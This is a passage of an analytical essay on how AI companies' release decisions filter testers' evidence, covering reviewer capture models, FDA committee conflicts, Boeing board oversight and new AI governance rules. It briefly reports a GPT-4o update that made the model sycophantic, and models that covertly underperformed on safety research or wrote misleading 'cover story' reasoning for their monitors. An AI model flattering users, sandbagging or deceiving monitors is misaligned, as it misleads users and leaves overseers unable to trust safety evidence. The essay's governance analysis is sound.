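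A fixed launch date can limit the time for testing, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-4o in spring 2024. According to a Washington Post report from that year, reprinted by the Sun Journal, the company had to apply its new Preparedness Framework to an important model for the first time. Leaders had set a launch date in May, and the company invited staff to a launch party before testing began. The testers fitted their evaluations into one week, although some employees complained. One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

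A representative of the preparedness team disagreed that the team had skimped on the tests and said that a week was enough to complete them. The representative admitted, however, that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team did not want to repeat the experience. The team had also warned the SAG that it would have limited time to analyse the results. The SAG's advice may therefore have been worse even if every test was sound, because judging whether a test was sensitive enough takes longer than reading its score.

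The team had taken the sensible precaution of agreeing in April with Mira Murati and other leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if anything alarming turned up. Testers need to be very sure of bad news before they ask a company to cancel a launch, and such a plan lets them ask it to swap versions instead. OpenAI said it had not cut corners and promised more time in future.

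### When testers feel uneasy

In April 2025, testers' doubts about an OpenAI update apparently reached the people deciding whether to release it, who gave them too little weight. The update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April, made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company explained that the standard evaluations had looked good and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

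OpenAI's release evaluations did not include a test for sycophancy, so the company had only a vague feeling to weigh against favourable numbers. It relied on the numbers and later called this the wrong decision. The trial may even have counted sycophancy as a strength, since people often like flattery.

Somebody needed to delay the update long enough to find out what the testers had noticed. A fuller report to the chief executive would not have solved the problem. OpenAI responded appropriately by promising to treat problems with a model's behaviour as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the measurements looked good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. The risk is that a vague feeling can then block any release. A company could let testers delay a release for a few days to investigate a worry they can't explain, but require them to produce an example before delaying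 it any longer.

### Staff doubts in November 2026

Employees described much more serious worries in late 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Some employees thought researchers would find technical solutions, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

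"Out of touch" could mean that executives were not getting the evidence, or that they had it and drew a different conclusion. The public record better supports the second explanation, at least for the general danger. Sam Altman promoted a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, quoting an essay by the company's chief executive. Six days after the Axios story, Anthropic announced its pause in releasing new advanced models.

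None of this shows whether executives had heard about any particular model's test results. The sources were also anonymous, and "many employees" could mean 30 people or 1,000. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed part of a recent model's training for security reasons and added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," which is a fair answer to employees who want to keep the strongest models inside the companies.

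A company could find out which explanation was right by separately asking its safety staff and its chief executive to estimate the chance that a specific model would cause a specific kind of harm. If the estimates were close, the staff and the chief executive would be disagreeing about how much risk to accept. If the staff said 10 percent and the chief executive said 1 percent, then either information was lost on its way to the chief executive, or the chief executive had a reason for optimism that the staff had not heard.

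### Getting the evidence through

Attaching written dissents to a recommendation takes little effort, and it would have addressed the central failure before the Challenger launch. If NASA had required Thiokol to list the engineers who disagreed and their reasons, the objection would have stayed in the recommendation even after Thiokol's managers changed their minds. The rule would also have to keep the dissent attached at each higher level, since Reinartz could otherwise have removed it.

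Dissents lose their value if every file contains several. A useful one would give the writer's estimate of the risk, the result that most supports it and the change that would satisfy them. The writer must also be willing to sign it, which depends on protection against retaliation.

Anthropic applies this idea well by requiring that internal criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer with the Risk Report, so both receive it before they decide. But it asks commenters only to find faults in the report, not to say whether they would approve the release. The policy also doesn't require that comments be forwarded in the writers' own words, so a drafter could condense 20 pages of criticism into a paragraph. Asking each commenter for a yes-or-no recommendation and forwarding the original text would fix both problems. A larger weakness is that the two decision makers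 may receive no such criticism of a model released between Risk Reports.

Sending the same report to management and the board at the same time bypasses the intermediary. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) had its preparedness team send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the company's leadership and the board. When the SAG's chair forwarded a case to leadership, the board and the preparedness team received it too. The team could therefore see how the chair had represented its work and object to any misrepresentation. The board was to receive documentation without having to ask for it.

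At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust ordinarily receive the Risk Report and the criticism only after the two officers have approved it. Sending everything to the officers, the board and the Trust at the same time would take no extra effort and would not give the board a veto. A director who spots a missing result is more useful before the decision than after it, though the officers might reasonably object that directors would start intervening in unfinished decisions. The bigger practical problem is that part-time directors may not read the full file without a summary, and if management writes the summary, sending the file to the board directly adds little. The evaluators should write the summary and send it to everyone.

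Final decision makers can also question the evaluators directly. A chief executive might choose two testers and ask them, without their managers present, which result worried them most and what they would have tested with another week. Their answers would show what the summary left out and what the deadline kept them from testing. Asking a whole meeting whether anyone objects is less useful, since people may follow the most senior person in the room.

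Questions can also put pressure on the people answering them. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy and Hardy had demanded that the engineers prove the launch unsafe, when contractors usually had to prove a launch safe. A chief executive who questions testers only when their findings threaten a launch will put the same pressure on them. Questioning a few testers before every major release, including releases that look safe, would make the practice routine and occasionally reveal a problem others had missed.

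None of these remedies helps if the evidence is wrong before any person reads it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it, which matters when models help prepare the evidence for a release. Mills's sources described advanced internal models that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading "cover story" reasoning for their monitors. Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI can automate the work of large research teams, companies consider whether models have manipulated much of the key evidence about their own safety. Evaluators would then need to repeat the most important tests without the model's help and tell the chief executive which results they could confirm.

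## Who can capture a chain of reviewers

A reviewer with sound evidence may still hide it if somebody rewards them for staying silent. Sometimes the two make an explicit deal. Probably more often, the reviewer notices that colleagues who help with launches get promoted and those who delay them don't.

### The price of silence

The economist Jean Tirole modelled such deals in an organisation with three levels: a principal who decides, a supervisor who gathers information, and an agent who does the work. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), an early version of an article published in 1986, gives the example of a worker who makes parts and an engineer who checks a sample for faults. The principal cannot tell which parts are faulty. If secret payments are impossible, the principal can get honest reports by paying the engineer a fixed salary, since the engineer then gains nothing by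 lying.

If the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the fixed salary stops working, because the engineer loses nothing by under-reporting the faults. In this extreme example the engineer's reports become worthless, and the principal would do better not to hire one.

Tirole expected most hidden rewards to be something other than money. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in two French state organisations usually sided with their workers and told their superiors little. At an AI company, a product team could praise a helpful reviewer in a performance assessment or offer them a good job on the next model.

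The price of honesty depends on how much the agent can offer. In the version of the model in Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot invent it. Let T be the agent's gain if the evidence stays hidden. Secret favours are awkward to deliver, so the supervisor gets only a fraction k of their value. The supervisor will report the evidence if the reward for doing so, s, satisfies

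s ≥ kT.

Suppose a product team will receive $2 million in bonuses if a model launches on time, and a reviewer values each dollar of favours at 30 cents. The company would have to pay the reviewer at least $600,000 for reporting a fault that stops the launch. Few companies would do that, but they could halve the launch bonus, which would lower the minimum reward to $300,000. Laffont found that the best response to capture includes weakening the supervised firm's incentives, even though this reduces efficiency somewhat.

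A company can also reduce k by making favours harder to exchange. Tirole argued that long relationships help people stick to secret bargains, which may explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. He also thought organisations rely on impersonal rules because of the danger of such bargains. A reviewer who applies a fixed pass mark can offer less in return for a favour than one who decides whether a risk is "acceptable".

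### Splitting the work between reviewers

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) argues that a government can make capture harder by dividing supervision among several regulators, even if all of them can be corrupted.

Suppose a model has a dangerous fault, and each of two tests has an independent 60 percent chance of revealing it. A single reviewer who runs both tests will find the fault 84 percent of the time. If the company offers that reviewer $600,000 for reporting it, the company will pay an average of $504,000 per faulty model.

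Now suppose the company gives each test to a different reviewer, and neither knows what the other has found. If the first reviewer hides the fault, there is a 60 percent chance that the second will report it, and the product team would then have no reason to return the favour. Silence is worth $600,000 to the first reviewer only 40 percent of the time, or $240,000 on average. A reward of $240,000 is therefore enough to keep them honest. The same reward is enough for the second reviewer, so the average cost falls to $288,000.

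This reward is too low if each reviewer expects the other to stay silent. Laffont dealt with this problem by paying the full amount, here $600,000, to a reviewer who reports alone and nothing when both report. The average cost is the same.

The saving disappears if the reviewers learn each other's findings before deciding whether to accept a favour, so a committee that discusses all the evidence together is closer to one reviewer than to several. Laffont said the major weakness of this kind of argument is its assumption that separate regulators will not collude. He also warned against having supervisors check each other, because they can easily trade favours. The 1999 result also depends on the technical assumption that regulators make only offers the firm would accept whatever it privately knows.

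Protecting against capture can require a different design than protecting against honest mistakes. A second reviewer who runs the same test as the first catches no new faults. But if both always get the same result and cannot coordinate, bribing one of them to hide a fault won't work, because the other will report it. A company worried about both problems could give its reviewers different tests and have another team repeat the most important ones.

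It can also separate the people who review a model before release from those who investigate an accident afterwards. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, found that this separation helps prevent capture, because a firm can't make one lasting bargain that covers both stages. Their example is Canada, where the transport department once set aviation safety standards, enforced them and investigated crashes. Concern about its independence led the government to create a separate board for investigations.

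In all these models, an honest principal who wants to know the truth sets the rewards. But an AI company's chief executive may want the launch more than anyone else. If so, dividing the work among reviewers whose jobs all depend on the chief executive may change very little.

### Vetoes and the direction of capture

Suppose three reviewers each hold a binding veto. A pro-release interest, such as an investor, captures each one independently with probability 20 percent. It must capture all three to get a dangerous model released, and it does so in 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, of cases. An interest that wants to block a release, such as a competitor, needs to capture only one. If it captures each reviewer independently with probability 5 percent, it gets at least one in 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent, of cases.

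The table compares this rule with others, assuming that the remaining reviewers always judge correctly and leaving out the final decision maker.

| Approvals required | Pro-release interest gets a dangerous model approved | Blocking interest stops a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Any two of three | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Any one of three | 48.8% | 0.01% |
| All three, but each interest captures all or none | 20% | 5% |

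If 80 percent of proposals are safe, requiring all three approvals beats majority rule once a false approval is more than about 5.6 times as bad as a false rejection. Severe AI harms would easily exceed that ratio. But the 5 percent figure might rise, since a competitor has more reason to try to win over a reviewer who can stop a launch alone. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny showed in 1993 that when several officials can each demand a bribe from the same firm, they may together demand too much. A safety reviewer with a veto could similarly hold up a launch to get more computing power for a favourite project.

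The last row shows what can happen when one person appoints all the reviewers. If that person favours the launch and chooses like-minded people, three vetoes offer no more protection than one. Partial dependence also weakens the panel. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the appointing authority fills the whole panel with allies, and that otherwise the pro-release interest captures each reviewer independently with probability 11 percent. Each reviewer's overall risk of capture is still about 20 percent, but the chance of capturing all three rises from 0.8 to about 10 percent, about half the increase that full dependence would cause.

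If the reviewers only advise, an investor who wants the launch needs to persuade only the chief executive. A competitor who has captured a reviewer gains nothing unless the chief executive follows that reviewer's advice.

### Ties and votes at the FDA

FDA advisory committee votes offer some of the best evidence on whether financial ties influence reviewers, because members disclose certain ties and vote in public. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared the votes and financial interests of 1,379 drug committee members. According to The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, the study covered 15,739 votes at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. On average, 13 percent of participants had a financial interest in a company whose product the committee was reviewing.

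Members without financial ties voted in favour of the drug's maker about 52 percent of the time. Members with ties to that company alone did so about 63 percent of the time, and those who served on its advisory board and no other company's did so 84 percent of the time. Members with ties to several firms showed no such bias, which the Milbank Quarterly (2016), the journal that published the study, called surprising.

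These gaps do not prove that money changed anyone's vote. A company may recruit experts who already like its drug, and an expert who advises only one company may know its drug unusually well. The effect on outcomes is also small. On a committee of 12, an average of 1.6 members would have a financial tie, and an 11-percentage-point rise in their support would add less than a fifth of a vote. That could still matter in a vote as close as the 7–6 split over eteplirsen.

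*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a more mixed result. Under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, financial ties had a consistent but weak link to votes for approval. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Expertise and other personal characteristics explained votes better than money did. Together, the two studies suggest that a company should worry more about reviewers who depend on a single interested party than about those who have worked for several.

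The FDA also takes money from the industry. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to have their applications reviewed, and industry fees of all kinds now provide nearly half of the agency's budget. A company pays whether or not the agency approves its drug, and its competitors pay too, so the fees don't reward the FDA for approving any particular product. But Congress must renew the fee programme every five years, after the agency negotiates the programme's terms with the industry.

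Those terms include review deadlines, which may be a more realistic danger than outright favouritism. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved just before their deadlines later had more safety problems. The FDA disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of it but stood by their conclusion. An AI evaluator whose contract promises a report within two weeks could face the same pressure, even if its fee is guaranteed.

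### Who appoints OpenAI's reviewers

OpenAI describes its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) as a cross-functional group of company leaders. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its chair and all its members, and when the same authority appoints every reviewer, several reviewers are little safer from capture than one. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them.

Short terms and a rotating chair give product teams less time to build up favours with a reviewer. But a member who wants to stay must please the chief executive every year. A single three-year term without reappointment would protect members better, though the company would lose experienced people. Members would still have to worry about their main jobs, because Appendix B of the framework has no rule against dismissing or demoting a member who gives unwelcome advice.

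Appendix B doesn't cover members' pay or shares either. Suppose a reviewer owns $3 million of company stock and expects a cancelled launch to cut its value by 5 percent. The reviewer would stand to lose $150,000 by recommending against the launch, and so would be tempted to support it even if nobody offered a favour. A company could pay its reviewers in cash, as the European bank in Berg's study paid its risk managers. This would remove the temptation, but probably also make the job less attractive to the best researchers, who could earn shares elsewhere in the company.

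The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's board has become more independent of the chief executive, Sam Altman. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee that May, Altman was one of the four directors leading it, so he would have helped oversee his own decisions. That September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman left the committee the same year.

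The SSC still overlaps with the board of the business it oversees. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the SSC had four members in November 2025, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Kolter can attend board meetings but cannot vote. Directors who serve on both bodies will know the company's plans early, which helps a committee that has to act before a launch. They will also have helped approve the revenue targets that a halted launch would put at risk. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release.

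In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Like Kolter, he will observe the company's board without a vote. If the committee's other members have not changed since 2025, two of its five members now do not sit on the company's board, up from one of four.

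Christiano is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies were hiring officials to influence regulation. According to the Foundation's announcement, Christiano will recuse himself at CAISI from all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations. His recusal addresses the direct conflict of interest, but CAISI loses an expert evaluator. Recusal can't solve the broader problem that other officials may treat AI companies more gently if they hope to work for one later.

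The Foundation owns a significant stake in the company and makes charitable grants, so stopping a release could reduce the money available for its other work. The agreements with California and Delaware are meant to keep this conflict of interest from affecting decisions, and they require that safety come before financial considerations. But a director can give the company the benefit of the doubt without breaking that rule.

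### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Anthropic has stricter rules for outside reviewers than for the people who make its decisions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must approve the selection of outside reviewers. Under Anthropic's policy, the reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in the company. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have close personal relationships, such as family ties, with anyone at Anthropic.

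The policy also warns against teams that depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. This addresses the exclusive ties that mattered in Pham-Kanter's study, but taken literally, the wording would allow a team that gets 90 percent of its income from AI companies. Anthropic also selects the candidates, so the LTBT can reject a reviewer it considers too friendly but cannot appoint a tougher one.

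The policy has no comparable conflict-of-interest rules for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who approve the report. The policy's promise to protect employees from retaliation for reporting violations might not cover an RSO who simply refuses to approve a release.

The LTBT could still support such an officer through the board. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026) described how the filing divides control. The LTBT elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost all other matters, the seven co-founders have 50.1 percent of the vote through a single share held by their company.

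This leaves public shareholders almost no way to force a launch by voting. They could still sell their shares, and a falling price would hurt employees who own stock. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would reduce their personal gain from a launch. They can give it away without losing their voting power.

The arrangement protects the company from outside investors better than it protects reviewers from the founders. Dario Amodei, a founder, is also the chief executive who approves releases with the RSO. The founders cannot use their special share to elect a more compliant board majority, and their control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The LTBT's power has no end date, but it can be amended. If the founders' votes count towards an amendment, the LTBT's independence depends partly on the people it is supposed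 to oversee.

When Anthropic described the LTBT in 2023, the trustees served one-year terms and chose their own successors. Choosing their own successors makes them less dependent on the chief executive than the members of OpenAI's SAG, who also have one-year terms. But trustees who share a blind spot may keep choosing successors who share it.

### What independence costs

Insiders know more than outsiders, so any reform that removes everyone with a stake in the company also removes much of that knowledge. An earlier version of Cooper and Golec's study, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, found that expertise on FDA committees dropped sharply after Congress effectively excluded members with financial conflicts. The problem may be worse in AI, because much of the relevant experience exists only inside a few companies. Christiano's time at OpenAI makes him less independent of the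 company, but it also helps him recognise a weak safety argument.

An uninformed reviewer can lose what Aghion and Tirole call real authority without anyone capturing them. SecureBio had only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before delivering preliminary findings. An outsider with a binding veto and so little time would have to either rely heavily on the company's account of the model or refuse anything that looked unfamiliar.

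Outsiders also have interests. The earlier version of Cooper and Golec's study found that links to advocacy groups influenced committee members' votes, sometimes towards approval and sometimes against it. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) points out that the FDA has paid less attention to conflicts of interest among patient and consumer representatives than among scientists. Some of these representatives belong to groups that drug companies fund. A committee could therefore exclude a scientist who consults for a company but seat a patient whose organisation takes the same company's money.

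An AI safety charity might depend on a donor who wants all frontier development to stop, or on a competitor's founder. Its reviewers might sincerely share the donor's view, which would make the influence hard to detect. Companies should ask outside reviewers who funds them and what those funders want, including funders who would welcome a refusal to release the model.

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic has begun working with could combine an outsider's independence with an insider's access. But Tirole's warning about long relationships applies to them too, because an evaluator who has worked beside the product team for two years may want the team's launches to succeed. An outside body could limit this risk by paying the evaluators, moving them between companies every year or so, and choosing their replacements itself.

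## Who answers for a filtered decision

After a released model causes an accident, investigators may find that everybody followed the procedure. When many officials contribute to a decision, each can blame another, and it is hard to hold anyone responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*.

Thompson would judge each person by whether their acts or omissions contributed to the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because this can punish an executive who could not have known of the danger. Thompson also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because this can treat a tester who objected like the manager who suppressed the objection.

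The first of these tests is hard to apply when more reviewers approve a release than are needed. Suppose a company requires two approvals out of three, and all three reviewers approve a dangerous model. Each can truthfully say that the release would have gone ahead without their approval. If that excuse works for one reviewer, it works for all three, and nobody caused the release. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, avoids this result by also counting an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had the other sufficient acts not occurred. If one reviewer had not approved, the other two approvals would both have been necessary, so all three reviewers share responsibility. The excuse would not arise if each reviewer held a binding veto, because any of them could have stopped the release.

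Thompson argues that executives can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. For example, a chief executive who allows only a week for testing and promises bonuses for an early launch should expect someone to cut corners.

Even when investigators have identified every individual fault, those faults may seem tiny beside the harm. Thompson therefore proposes making specific people responsible in advance for the design of the organisation. An executive who knows that the safety group always gets its reports two days before launch, and doesn't change the schedule, can be held responsible for that, whatever else contributed to the accident. At Anthropic, the board shares this responsibility because it approves changes to the safety policy, while at OpenAI it falls mainly on the company's leadership.

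### Four failures and the records that expose them

A reviewer who passes a dangerous model may have been careless or unlucky. To tell which, an investigator needs the evidence as it stood before launch, along with the reviewer's conclusion and estimate of the risk. If the test results showed the fault, the reviewer should have caught it. If no test covered it, the investigator should ask who chose the tests and who set the deadline.

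When a reviewer wrongly stops a safe model, the team that re-examines rejected proposals needs to know why the reviewer refused and what evidence would have justified approval. The reviewer should write both down when refusing.

The file must contain the original recommendation and the superior's signed reasons to expose an override, like the material the FDA publishes. But a chief executive can avoid creating this record by letting the safety group know informally that a negative recommendation would be unwelcome. If the group then changes its advice, the file will show agreement. Recording each member's opinion before the group talks to the chief executive would make the change visible.

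A superior's failure to ask questions is the hardest failure to detect, because it leaves no document. The company needs a log of what it sent the superior, when it sent it, and what the superior asked. It also needs a rule that the superior must ask certain questions before every major release, because otherwise a log with no questions could mean that none were needed.

### What directors have to know

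Delaware courts have ruled on when directors are liable for failing to keep themselves informed. In a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark, a judge held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that keeps them informed about whether the company obeys the law. A later ruling, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), describes two ways directors can breach this duty. They can make no real attempt to create a reporting system, or they can create one and consciously ignore it.

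Plaintiffs seldom win these cases. They must show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. A board that sets up a sensible system and still misses a danger has not breached the duty.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the duty more strictly to a risk central to a company's business. An ice cream maker had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three customers died. Its board had no food safety committee and no regular schedule for discussing food safety. Managers had given the directors favourable information but left out important reports that gave a very different picture.

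### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The plane had software that pushed its nose down when it tilted too far up, relying on a single sensor that could fail. Stockholders sued the directors on the company's behalf for the billions of dollars it had lost. The judge ruled before trial and had to accept the stockholders' well-supported allegations, so the ruling does not establish that those allegations were true.

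None of the board's five standing committees was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee focused on financial risks and, according to the complaint, never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX before regulators grounded it. When the directors approved the plane's development in August 2011, they asked about engine options, schedules and customer contracts. Three people who were there said no director asked how larger engines would affect safety. The board then left the final specifications to the chief executive.

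Boeing had intermediate reviewers on its Safety Review Board, which handled safety concerns but operated below the most senior officers and had no way to report to the directors. In the summer of 2018, a longtime manager at the 737 factory wrote about being hesitant to put family members on a Boeing plane. Some employees' complaints reached senior management, but none reached the board of directors.

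After the first crash, the directors depended on the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, for information. He first wrote to them a week later, telling them in half a page that the fleet was safe, without mentioning the software. Meanwhile, the US aviation regulator estimated that without a fix the existing fleet would have a fatal crash every two to three years.

The directors first discussed the crash together on an optional call, and there are no minutes of it. At their December meeting they set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In late February they decided to postpone any investigation of their own, and the second plane crashed within two weeks.

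Zurn allowed the oversight claim to proceed on both grounds. The directors had set up no committee or regular process for monitoring aircraft safety, and they had then allegedly ignored the first crash as a warning. Boeing pointed out that its audit committee oversaw risk in general and had sometimes dealt with safety, but Zurn did not accept that occasional discussion amounted to a monitoring system. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the stockholders had not shown that the board was incapable of pursuing those claims itself. The case later settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, and insurers paid.

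The quality of the directors' records mattered, as did their conduct. The law firm Weil (2021) noted the court's inference that if Boeing's documents contained nothing clearing the directors, no such information existed. A director who asks the right question in an unrecorded call may later be unable to prove it.

Boeing's directors created a temporary committee on aircraft safety in April 2019. Its chair, Edmund Giambastiani, proposed sending the Safety Review Board's reports to the audit committee and sharing them with the full board, which would have created the missing reporting channel to the directors. But he was the only director at more than half of the committee's 18 fact-finding sessions. An AI company that sets up a safety committee should record who attends and what they ask.

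### How far the duty reaches AI companies

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must also weigh the interests of people the company materially affects. The directors still have a duty to oversee central risks, although it is uncertain how a court would apply the Boeing ruling to a frontier AI developer.

Model safety is arguably as central to these companies as aircraft safety was to Boeing. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* notes that courts have applied the reasoning in *Marchand* to a drug company that failed to comply with FDA rules. That reasoning is harder to apply to AI developers because aircraft, food and drugs were already heavily regulated, while few laws dealt specifically with frontier AI before 2026. California now requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks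 they publish, so a board that ignored whether its company was complying would be more exposed to liability.

Both companies separate their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. Anthropic describes its Frontier Compliance Framework as the document that meets California's requirements and its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. If Anthropic's chief executive approved a release without the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval, a stockholder might be able to show that the company broke its policy but not that it broke the law. The answer is less clear for OpenAI, because its compliance document refers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves releases.

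Anthropic's directors would probably pass the first part of the test, because they receive regular reports on catastrophic risk. They would be more vulnerable if a report arrived with serious staff objections and the minutes showed no discussion of them. That risk could tempt managers to keep alarming material out of the board's papers, but *Marchand* gives directors a reason to insist on seeing it.

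OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to a nonprofit, which has no stockholders who could sue its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the nonprofit instead, and they can enforce specific promises in the safety agreements.

A more basic limit is that the duty protects the company. A stockholder who wins recovers money for the company's losses, and people harmed by a model cannot bring the claim. If the harm fell entirely on strangers and cost the company little, the stockholders would have little to recover.

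Stockholders can also sue directors for failing to balance the public benefit against profit, but they generally need to own at least 2 percent of the company. In a listed company, $2 million in shares is enough if that is less than 2 percent. Anthropic's listing would therefore let many more investors sue, though the law gives directors wide discretion over the balance.

### What the newer rules require

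Governments have begun to set rules for AI companies' internal procedures. The table compares four of these rules on whether someone is accountable, whether the company must record disagreement about a release, and whether information reaches the board.

| Rule | Accountable person | Record of disagreement | Link to the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | None named; the company describes its governance practices | Not required | Directors receive employees' anonymous reports and the responses every quarter |
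| New York's RAISE Act | The 2025 bill required designated senior staff; amendments moved the act towards California's model | Not required | No comparable reports |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies assign responsibilities to executives | Not required, but the company must justify accepting the risk | Oversight by a board committee or another independent body |
| White House Accord | None named; calls for a safety team and an auditor | Not required | An independent board committee receives reports |

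California's act requires large developers to explain how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But a company could comply while letting its chief executive override the safety group in private, as long as it followed the procedure it had described. The New York legislature's original approach was better on this point, because it would at least have given somebody a defined duty to ensure compliance.

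The EU code divides responsibility in the most detail. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The code distinguishes between overseeing risks, managing them, monitoring how others manage them, and checking that the whole system works. A company can meet the standard for monitoring by appointing an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development. OpenAI puts no such restriction on its chief executive's delegate.

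In its published summary of how it follows the code, OpenAI assigns responsibility to two companies, OpenAI OpCo in the United States and OpenAI Ireland in the EU, without naming an executive. Its written justification for accepting a model's risks draws on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations only "as available and appropriate". If leadership decided before the group made a recommendation, the justification could therefore be complete without one.

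The White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, has a stronger link to the board. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have controls on its models, an internal team to check them and an outside auditor to assess them. An independent committee of directors should receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. If the reports go straight to the directors, the chief executive cannot decide what they hear. However, the auditor assesses whether the controls work, which may not include judging whether a particular release was wise.

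The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. They have set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

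President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. A company that misses a deadline may face embarrassment but no fine. Still, written commitments could matter in a later lawsuit, because directors who had agreed to receive safety reports would find it hard to argue that they weren't expected to read them.

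None of the four rules requires a record of disagreement, though this would be one of the easiest things to require. A regulator could ask for every reviewer's recommendation and the final decision maker's reasons without having to judge whether the release was safe.

### Reporting around the reviewers

An employee who thinks a manager has withheld a warning needs another way to report it. Anthropic lists three channels: an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety concerns, and an anonymous channel for violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the October 2024 version of that policy, anonymous reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promised that employees could take complaints about that officer to the board and would be protected from retaliation. The officer and the chief executive both approve the decisions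 that employees may want to challenge, so complaints about either one need a route to the board.

OpenAI's framework directs employees to its Raising Concerns Policy, which the company published in 2024 after criticism of agreements that restricted what departing employees could say about it. The policy includes an anonymous hotline, and employees may also go to government agencies. But the channels at both companies mainly suit reports of misconduct or broken rules, and a chief executive who overrides the Safety Advisory Group breaks no rule. If Sam Altman invented a legal exemption, as Mira Murati's testimony suggested, an employee could report that as a violation, but one who only thought he had accepted too much risk would have a weaker case.

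California's act adds legal protection for employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling a state or federal authority, or certain people inside the company, about a violation of the act. The same protection covers reports of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they are still protected if they turn out to be wrong.

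This should cover most members of a safety group, but it may not cover a product engineer who happens to see an unreviewed launch. California's general whistleblower law does protect employees who report lawbreaking. Neither the safety researcher nor the engineer gets the same protection for going to a newspaper. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

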